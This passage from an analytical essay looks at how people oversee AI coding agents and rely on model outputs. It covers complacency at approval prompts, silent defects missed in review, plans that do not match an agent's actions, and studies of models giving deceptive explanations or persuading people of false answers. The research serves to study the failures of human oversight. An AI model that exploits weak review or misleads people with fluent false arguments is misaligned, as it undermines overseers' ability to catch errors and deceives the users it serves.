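| Relying on a model and not achieving the desired outcome (Ibrahim and colleagues) | A stated goal, enough time to see the result, and a comparison group to allow for luck | Condemns Anna for the flood and approves of Ben |
| Adoption by component and across turns (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Drafts, final texts and full conversations | Shows how much Carla kept, but not whether she should have kept it |
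| Overdependence (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Tests of unaided skill over months or years | Cannot classify a single decision |
| Accepting incorrect recommendations, with behaviour as a warning sign (Liu and colleagues) | Planted errors and detailed records of mouse and keyboard use | Misses Ben if his output has no errors, and may mistake haste for overreliance |
| Cognitive surrender (Shaw and Nave) | A record of how closely people examined the output, which the experiments lacked | Includes sensible deference, and accuracy alone cannot reveal it |

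## Complacency and the human review of AI agents

Anna, Ben and Carla each received a piece of text and decided what to do with it. People who use an AI agent, a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, also have to supervise work as it happens. Suppose the hospital with the appointments page asks a coding agent to add online cancellation. The agent proposes a plan and works for two hours, changing 30 files and asking several times for permission to run a command. It then reports that all tests pass. The developer in charge approves the plan, clicks "yes" at every prompt, tries one cancellation and puts the new version online. A week later, the hospital finds that cancelled appointments still take up slots in the doctors' calendars.

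The developer seems complacent because they monitored the agent less than its possible failures warranted and let one through. But researchers developed the idea of complacency by studying people who monitor a running process, and the developer's job differs from monitoring a running process in four ways.

### Watching gauges and reviewing agents

Participants in the 1993 gauge experiment could look at their gauges whenever they chose. The developer could follow the agent's log for two hours, but that would defeat the purpose of handing over the work. In practice, the developer looks when the agent asks for something or stops. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

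The gauge watchers had also practised spotting a drifting pointer, so they knew what a failure looked like. Someone reviewing an agent's work has no standard sign to look for when a cancelled appointment still fills a slot. Some of an agent's failures produce a signal, such as a failed test, but noticing those takes little vigilance.

Participants in the gauge experiment could not change how the computer did its monitoring, but the developer could have forbidden the agent to touch certain files, split the job into smaller ones, or added a line to the plan requiring every cancellation to free its slot. A developer who does this well has less to watch for afterwards.

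Finally, reviewing an agent's work can take far longer than glancing at a gauge, which takes about a second. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Reading all of it at 500 lines an hour would take 20 to 40 hours a week.

### How often a reviewer should look

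Judging that someone monitored "less than warranted" requires a standard for how much monitoring is warranted. Each malfunction in the gauge experiment stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught about half of those the computer missed. Whether that was too little monitoring depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with the other two tasks. The misses alone do not show that a participant monitored too little, because anyone who looks only some of the time will miss something.

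Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, offer a standard for when users should check an agent's work. Their model divides a task into steps, each with some chance of going wrong, and assumes that an error spoils every later step. After each step, the agent either carries on or asks the user to confirm the work so far. A user who finds something wrong goes back to the last confirmed step, checks each later step until they find the error, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. The researchers use the model to find the confirmation points that minimise the user's expected time.

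If all steps are alike and errors are rare, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Let c be the time one check takes, q the chance that a step goes wrong, and w the time needed to inspect and redo one step. Checking every n steps takes c/n per step. An error happens halfway through the interval on average and wastes about nw/2, so errors add about qnw/2 per step. The total time is smallest when n = √(2c/(qw)).

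If a check takes one minute, inspecting and redoing a step takes 30 seconds, and the agent makes an error in 2% of steps, the user should check about every 14 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval is about 28 steps. A user who checks a more accurate agent half as often may therefore be following the standard exactly.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants finished 13.5% faster with the model's confirmation points than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The extra checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. The simulated agent went wrong on 7% to 12.5% of steps, in line with real agents of 2025, so about two thirds of tasks would have contained an error. Current agents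 probably need far fewer checks.

The model measures only time. If step 9 of the hospital's job permanently deletes old appointment records, a check at step 14 comes too late, even if the schedule is efficient. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions as a future addition. The model also treats the time an agent spends redoing work as the user's time, which is reasonable if the user is waiting at the screen but less so if the user is away.

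A more serious limitation is the assumption that a user who looks at faulty work will recognise the fault. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. This matters less for gauges, because a second glance gives another chance to see the pointer. But if the hospital's developer repeats the same test cancellation, it will succeed again and still not reveal the fault. A standard for reviewing agents therefore has to cover what a check can reveal as well as how often to make one.

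### What people do with approval prompts

Permission prompts most closely resemble the old monitoring task. Before running a command, the agent shows it to the user and waits for a "yes" or "no". The user can read most commands in seconds and can often tell when one is dangerous.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to stepping in when something needs attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats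 the rise in interruptions as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Both descriptions fit, because an interruption rate of 9% is nearly twice 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. Neither figure measures whether people stepped in when they should have. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who dislike letting an agent work alone may also give up long before their 750th session, which could explain some of the change.

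Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company published this figure when it replaced most of the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will approve 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, but few people have such preferences about routine commands like listing the files in a folder.

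An experiment in the same article is more informative. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. That probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but it doesn't explain the decline, because it was true throughout the study. The decline could have arisen if the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous command were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, it resembles the classical pattern, in which people stop checking after long stretches without trouble.

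One can also estimate how much checking prompts warrant. Suppose reading a command takes five seconds and catches 90% of dangerous ones, and running a dangerous command would destroy ten hours of work. By the same calculation used for the revenue figure, reading is worthwhile if more than about one command in 6,500 is dangerous. A developer working on a throwaway prototype may reasonably think that dangerous commands are rarer than that, or that there is little to destroy, but approving commands unread on a live hospital system is hard to defend.

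### Silent defects in "Looks Fine to Me"

An agent's finished work is harder to judge than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass hidden checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

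Each participant saw each of three conditions twice. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but did not make the code fail the checks. In the third, the defect was blatant, because the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

One silent defect was in a function that kept a running total of a member's charges. The function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

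Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not correct the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high in these 43 cases as in the ones they corrected, so it was a poor guide to whether a defect remained. Success rose with programming skill, with beginners correcting 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents showed no association with success.

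Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they corrected the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they did not. The longer time includes working out what was wrong and repairing it, which participants could do only after noticing the defect, so the difference does not establish that they missed defects because they hurried. The averages don't isolate how much longer participants spent looking before they found the defect.

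The researchers also traced what each participant did to check the code, which shows where the 43 failures came from.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
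| Recognised the defect but did not manage to correct it | 4 |

Only the six cases in the first row clearly show participants looking too little. In the other 37, participants did more than the experiment required, but their checks missed the defect, they misread the result, or their repair failed. Complacency in the old sense, an unjustified assumption that all is well, also describes these participants poorly, because they checked before assuming all was well, though the evidence they relied on was too weak.

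The second round of tasks supports this reading. After participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, they corrected 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, in just over 91% of cases, but more of these checks targeted the actual requirements, and participants recognised defects more often. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may each explain part of the improvement.

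One result does look like classical complacency. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect.

Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this suggestive. The 24 cases came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. Participants who met the silent defect before the blatant one in the same round corrected 39% of the silent defects. If extra care had worn off, the group of six should have fallen back to about that rate, not to 9%, so something else probably lowered their rate. They may have been tired, because the silent defect was always their last task of the round, or they may have had harder tasks, since correction rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.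 The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but six unusual people could still have produced it.

Across all the cases, participants corrected silent defects about as often before a blatant defect (39%) as after one (40%). (The counts for the two smaller groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) This comparison is also confounded, because half of the "before" cases came from the second round, when the participant had already met a blatant defect in the first.

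The experiment also had no condition in which people wrote the code themselves. A programmer working alone might have forgotten about refunds too. The 43 failures show that review often did not work, but not that the agent made people less careful.

### Plans and test results in place of code

The hospital's developer relied on a plan and a message about tests, and experienced developers do much the same. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

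Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts work. In "a priori control", developers set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In "co-planning", they draft a plan with the agent, break the job into parts or write a crucial fragment of code themselves. In "real-time monitoring", they follow the agent as it works, and in "post hoc review", they examine the result.

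The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that they could skip these checks because they had already divided the work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly and that they could test separately. These developers relied on planning instead of watching. They would count as extremely complacent by the standard of the gauge experiment, because counting how often they looked at the log would miss most of their supervision.

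The developers' review of finished work is more questionable. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer argued that if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

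Dhanorkar and colleagues say that these habits are "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" to systems that produce too much for anyone to follow. While they were still analysing the interviews, one researcher saw the habits as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping.

Some evidence suggests that developers review code more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer read and approved every line for serious projects, because colleagues working on other parts of the system would need to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes made only for a demonstration. Efficient sampling should follow this pattern. A factory that inspects one component in 50 is not complacent if the components are cheap, faults are rare and the inspected ones resemble the rest.

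But a plan is a separate document, not a sample of the code, and reading it carefully shows only what the agent intended to do. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it took. One agent listed 4 July as the start date it had chosen for a trip, but the screen showed 9 July, so a reviewer who read only the list would have missed the error.

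People may also judge the plans themselves poorly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both and some neither.

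Three of the six original plans had faults. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the faulty ones about as often as the sound ones. On average, about 87% trusted a plan of either kind to produce a correct result.

However, the quality of the plan did not reliably predict the result. With no human involvement, the agent succeeded 78% of the time on a credit card task with a faulty plan, but only 6% of the time on a trip with a sound one, because it kept choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. He and colleagues score trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the plan usually led to the right result. Someone who correctly judged the trip plan to be sound, and so expected the agent to succeed, would usually have been wrong.

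Letting people edit plans had mixed effects. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. On an alarm-setting task, where the plan was already sound, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who did not also approve each step.

Approving each step helped most on the trip task, where the error appeared while the agent was working. Among people who could not edit the plan, approval raised success from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and approve succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, and either kind of involvement took more mental effort. Being able to review helped little unless people could see the fault at that point and knew how to correct it.

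Tests are better evidence than plans because they run the actual code, but they reveal only the faults that someone has thought to test for. Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She could not have reviewed the code herself. She approved proposals, tried changes in a private version of the system, and made the final decision about what went live, while other agents and automatic checks examined what she could not see.

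Several of those checks gave false reassurance. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 90 of 100 checks had passed and the other 10 had never run.

The operator responded by deliberately recreating particular failures and confirming that the relevant test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. One person's experience cannot show how well this works in general, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure. But her experience suggests how to tell economical sampling from complacency. A reviewer has grounds for leaving the code unread if she knows which faults a test would catch and has seen it catch one.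 Knowing only that the tests passed is not enough, even though the review may take the same few seconds either way.

By this standard, trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest of the four habits to justify, because sensible sampling would put more checking where the reviewer knows less about the likely errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this habit. Yet one of their examples is a developer who released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". More effort would not have helped much, because the developer lacked the knowledge to spot an error. Choosing a familiar language or asking a colleague who knew Go might have helped more.

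### Which failures of review are complacency

Complacency fits the unread permission prompts well. The user is present, the evidence is on the screen, reading it takes seconds, and people seem to read less after many uneventful prompts. It also fits a developer who leaves an agent running for hours on a live system and never looks at an error message that anyone would have understood. In both cases, looking more often would have exposed the problem, and the stakes justified the effort.

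Automation bias is the better term when a reviewer treats a passing test as a substitute for examining the work. The six cases in which participants relied on the compulsory checks alone fit this description, because the instructions had warned them that the checks were incomplete. The message that the tests had passed was true, but these participants made an omission error by treating the absence of a failed test as a sign that nothing was wrong. Those who only asked the agent to check its own code relied on a second automated cue instead of inspecting the code themselves.

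Neither automation bias nor complacency describes a person who tests for the wrong problem or misreads the result. "Misdirected checking" would be a plainer name for this. Calling such people complacent suggests that they should be more vigilant, but more vigilance would produce more of the same checks. They need a clearer list of requirements, better examples to test, or more knowledge of the subject.

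Some failures begin before there is anything to monitor. For example, if an agent deletes a hospital's records because nobody restricted its access, the person who set it up delegated badly, even if a reviewer later read every line of the log.

The hospital's developer did several of these things. Clicking "yes" at every prompt on a live system was complacent, but it did not cause the calendar problem, because no single command was dangerous. Accepting the message about the tests was automation bias if the developer did not know what the tests covered. The test cancellation was a misdirected check, since it showed that a patient could cancel but not that the slot became free. Opening the doctor's calendar afterwards would have taken less than a minute, but the developer would have needed to think of doing it.

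## Fluent explanations and the line between automation bias and persuasion

A language model usually gives an argument along with its answer, so a person may accept the answer because they trust the source, because the argument convinces them, or both. Someone convinced by a model's reasons for a wrong answer has at least looked at some evidence, as has a reviewer who misreads a test result. Pilots could not make this kind of mistake with a fire alarm, because an alarm gives no reasons. A pilot who believes the alarm either trusts it or has checked something else.

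### Trusting the source and believing the argument

People can accept a claim because of who or what made it, which is deference, or because of the reasons given for it, which is persuasion by content.

Suppose a manager asks a language model whether a supplier may raise its prices before the contract ends. The model answers yes and gives three reasons: clause 12 lets the supplier pass on higher costs, the price of steel has risen 20% since the contract began, and the parts are mostly steel. The statements about steel are true, but clause 12 covers only fuel costs.

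One manager reads only the "yes" in the AI's answer and pays the higher price. This is deference, and it is also automation bias if the manager could easily have checked the contract. Another manager reads the whole argument, remembers that steel has become more expensive, sees that the conclusion follows, and pays. The second manager did think, but the reasoning, though valid, started from a false premise. A mistaken lawyer could have misled the manager in the same way.

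Even with an argument to assess, a person may still defer to the model on some points. The second manager already knew about steel but relied on the model for what clause 12 covers. If the manager could have checked the contract, accepting that statement unchecked was automation bias, however carefully the manager thought about the rest. It is therefore more accurate to apply the distinction to each statement than to the whole answer.

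In principle, two questions separate the mechanisms. The source was enough if the manager would have accepted a bare "yes" from this model, and the argument was enough if the manager would have accepted it without knowing where it came from. Nobody can answer either question by watching one decision, but researchers can answer both for a group of people by running an experiment.

### Fluency and length as cues

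An opponent can reply that the second manager is rare. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users confuse a polished style with reliability, and that fluent, persuasive language makes automation bias worse. Kim and colleagues likewise expect people who lack time or expertise to rely on superficial signs of quality, such as fluency. On this view, most users see a confident, well-organised paragraph, take it as a sign that the answer is good and don't check further. The paragraph then works like a green light on an instrument panel, and automation bias is the right name for the users' behaviour.

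This view has some support from older psychology. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Parasuraman and colleagues used another of Langer's ideas, premature cognitive commitment, to explain complacency.

The best-known evidence about length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In one part of the research, 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw some answers with a long explanation (about 115 words for one of the models), some with a short one (about 34 words), and some with no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from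 wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

This result is consistent with both the use of length as a cue and persuasion. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's own answers to those questions. A person who weighs every sentence of a plausible argument about an unfamiliar subject will also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment therefore can't show whether participants read the long explanations closely or only noticed their length.

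Kim and colleagues' experiment with difficult factual questions provides better evidence that an explanation can lead people to stop looking for more information. When the model was wrong and gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants were likely to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%. Twenty-eight participants also wrote that they had rejected answers that came without an explanation.

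People may also take an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer. Many of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues observed using ChatGPT did so, at least for some kinds of answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the process behind the answer. Such a mismatch matters a great deal to a manager who thinks, "It has clearly worked this out properly, so it is probably right," but not to one who judges the argument only by its premises and logic. The first manager is deferring to the source because of the argument.

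### A test with four conditions

An experiment could separate automation bias from persuasion by giving four groups of people the same wrong answer. The first group would see only the answer, with no stated source. The second would see it labelled as coming from an AI, the third would see it with an argument but no label, and the fourth would see it with both. The numbers below are invented and show the share of each group that ends up with the wrong answer.

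| | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 15% | 35% |
| AI label | 30% | 60% |

The label alone adds 15 percentage points to the error rate, which is the effect of the source. The argument alone adds 20. If the two worked independently, the error rate with both would be 15 + 15 + 20 = 50%. The actual rate is 60%, so combining them adds another 10 points. This could happen because people examine an argument less closely when they trust its source, or because a good argument makes them trust the source more.

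However, these 10 points depend on the scale. Many researchers analyse such results as odds, the number of people who get the answer wrong for each person who gets it right. The label multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.4, and the argument by about 3.1. Applying both multipliers to the first group gives an error rate of 57%, only three points short of 60%. From the same data, one researcher could report that AI labels make arguments more dangerous and another that the two hardly interact. The experiment would also need about 630 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point combined effect, if each person answered one question.

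A defender of the cue theory would object that the 20 points for the argument include the effect of its fluency and length. A fifth condition could separate out that effect by showing unlabelled text that is just as long and fluent but gives no real support for the answer. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 27% of people in this condition chose the wrong answer. Then 12 of the 20 points would come from the appearance of an argument and 8 from its content.

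Removing the label does not rule out the source's influence either, because readers may guess who wrote the text. The experimenters would need to ask participants afterwards who they thought wrote it, or tell some of them that the advice came from a randomly chosen stranger.

### Experiments that vary the argument

None of the real studies discussed here includes all four conditions. Several keep the AI source constant and vary what comes with the answer, so they can measure the effect of an argument but not the effect of the source.

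*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and explanations added another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong verdicts lowered belief by 1.72 points, and explanations by a further 0.72. In both cases the explanation accounted for about 30% of the total change, and the rest came from a simple "true" or "false" labelled as an AI's verdict.

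Two further results suggest that the verdict and the explanation worked in different ways. People who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled by bare verdicts, but adding an explanation did not have a significantly larger effect on them than on others. If explanations worked mainly by making the machine seem trustworthy, one might expect their effect to depend more on people's attitude to machines. These results are only suggestive, because Danry and colleagues measured trust after the task, when participants had already seen the verdicts.

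The other result concerns whether the explanations were logically valid, which the researchers defined as whether an explanation's truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. Invalid explanations were significantly less effective at making people believe false headlines, with a drop of 0.35. Since roughly half of the explanations were invalid, this suggests that an explanation that didn't support the verdict added little to the verdict alone. This is close to the fifth condition described above, and it is evidence against the idea that any fluent paragraph will persuade people. Kim and colleagues' finding that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself is also evidence against that idea. However, validity had no statistically significant effect for true headlines, and the explanations came from GPT-3, a model several generations old.

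The classification of explanations as honest or deceptive also deserves some caution. Danry and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange. This example comes from a set of trivia questions, not the headlines.

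*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. A model told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

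The number of facts could itself be a cue, although this looks at first like persuasion by content. When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short to check that many claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so participants were not just responding to better evidence.

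### Conversations and bare hints

The third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-condition test. In it, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then received advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. The last of the five was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students discussed each question with a language model, while others saw a single line from an "LLM Assistant" stating the supposedly correct answer.

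After the conversation, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after the one-line hint. Jones and colleagues estimate from the students' stated confidence that about 3% would have switched by chance. On these figures, the hint from an AI accounts for about 14 percentage points and the conversation for another 25. The 3% was calculated rather than measured in a group that received no advice, and overconfident students may change their minds more often than their confidence implies.

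The 25 points also reflect more than the effect of an argument, because a conversation takes longer, responds to objections and can flatter the student. Across the four experiments, students and other participants were more likely to be persuaded when the model's opening message flattered them, although Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the back-and-forth seems to add persuasive effect even when both versions contain arguments. The description of the source also differed, because the hints named an AI while the instructions for conversations apparently mentioned only "an advisor". Most students probably recognised the AI anyway, since 94% of those who talked to a model in a later experiment with the same wording did.

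The missing condition is an argument that does not come from an AI. Jones and colleagues came closer to it in their fourth experiment, in which the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions, and nobody was told which. On the final question, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time when it argued for a false answer, compared with 33% for human advisors. Human advisors succeeded about as often as GPT-5 (65%) only when they argued for a true answer.

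This gap could reflect better arguments or the fact that nearly everyone recognised the model as an AI. The people who talked to human advisors provide limited evidence on this, because 53% of them thought they had been talking to an AI. About half were persuaded whichever they believed (51% in one group and 47% in the other). Thinking that an argument came from an AI therefore seems to have made little difference, although only 123 people had a human advisor, and they formed their own beliefs instead of receiving a label at random.

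### Whether people weigh what they read

In the third experiment, among students who never learned the right answers, the model won 81% of its early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. If fluency alone persuaded people, equally fluent true and false arguments would succeed equally often. One-line hints showed no such advantage for right answers (25% when right and 32% when wrong), so something in the conversations beyond the bare answers helped students tell true answers from false ones.

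The comparison is imperfect because the model also argued differently when it was wrong, for example by using less mathematics. Some false claims were hard to argue for. When the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, not day 9, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that this advantage for the truth depended on what people already believed. Among those who were 90% confident in their first answer, true arguments succeeded about 17 points more often than false ones. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. This partly reconciles the two views. People do weigh an argument against what they know, but when they know nothing relevant, reading it carefully works little better than judging it by its length. People often consult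 language models about the subjects they know least about.

### Experiments that vary the source

The opposite approach is to keep the words the same and change their apparent author. In the cooperation experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, advice given without any argument was far more effective when it was labelled as coming from an AI than from an expert. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the source alone.

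People seem to rate fallacious arguments as more logical when told that a human wrote them. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI and 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. Ratings of sound comments hardly differed between labels.

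So people gave bad arguments almost no extra credit for an AI label but a lot for a human one. People who saw a label naming a human as the main author also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. A trusted source may therefore affect people partly by making them read less critically, which is one way a label and an argument could have a combined effect. Nahar and colleagues can separate the effect of the source from the effect of an argument's quality, but not from the effect of having an argument at all, because every comment contained one. They also taught participants about fallacies beforehand and asked them to judge logic, which probably made participants more critical than they would be when looking for an answer.

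Other studies of labels measure how people rate advice, not whether they accept errors. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI-written advice scored about half a standard deviation higher with an expert label than with no label. Labels made little difference in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), where people preferred AI-written relationship advice even when the label named a human author. But 31% of participants there failed a check of whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, conversations with a model weakened false beliefs whether or not participants knew they were dealing with an AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which describes the experiment, attributes the effect to the message.

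These results make it doubtful that an "AI" label has one fixed effect. It may help when the task looks like calculation or prediction, and have no effect on a comment on the news. The 15 points for the source in the invented example could be zero or negative in another task.

A source's track record can matter more than its label. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students learned the right answer after each conversation. If the model had been right on the first four questions, its false argument on the fifth persuaded 67% of them. If it had been wrong on all four, it persuaded 21%. For one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 6%. A good record therefore raised persuasion by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 with hints, but the researchers' main test, which used odds rather than percentage points, found no clear difference between these two effects. Students who received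 no feedback did not appear to learn from the record. A model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for one that had been right four times, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the remedy depends on the mechanism

If people accept wrong answers because they have stopped thinking, prompting them to think harder should help. Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance for this reason. Thinking harder should also help people notice when an argument's conclusion does not follow. Danry and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI system turned relevant information into questions, and people became better at recognising logically flawed statements.

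A good false argument is harder to resist this way. The argument about clause 12 contains no contradiction or faulty step, so the manager could reread it ten times and become more certain each time. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who did well on a test of resisting tempting first answers were not significantly better protected against wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. In their 2024 preprint, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But they gave this rating after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel knowledgeable.

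People who enjoy effortful thinking seem to be somewhat harder to persuade. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, a one-standard-deviation increase in that enjoyment was associated with about four percentage points less persuasion. But the instructions also warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants still sided with the model in about nine in ten of the final disagreements, on questions where they were unsure. The warning clearly was not enough, but because every group received it, it is unclear how much worse the result would have been without it.

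Feedback worked much better, even against a full argument, because it brought in information from outside the conversation. For the manager, that information is in the contract. Asking the manager which of the three statements they know only from the model would be more useful than telling them to "think carefully". That is the statement about clause 12, and reading the clause would settle whether it is true.

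## Reliance on AI where no answer is correct

The manager could check what clause 12 covers in the contract, but nobody can look up whether it is right to kill one person to save five, whether to leave a partner, or whether social media is good for society. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in such cases but may matter more, because it can affect a person's well-being, identity and autonomy.

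It seems possible to rely too much on AI advice even when no answer is correct. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether to leave Tom, her partner of six years, reads the word "leave" and packs a bag. Most people would think she relied on it too much, even if they had no idea whether she should have left. If only a wrong output could make reliance unwarranted, that judgment would be mistaken, but it is hard to say what other standard she fell short of.

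### Three reasons why an answer may be missing

Some questions have no true answer. Two titles for an essay may be equally good, and nothing learned later would show that one was correct. Other questions have an answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether Tom will keep his promise to stop gambling. A third group of questions can only be judged by the person's own values. A chatbot can be wrong about whether Maya wants children, but only Maya can tell that it is wrong, and she may not be sure.

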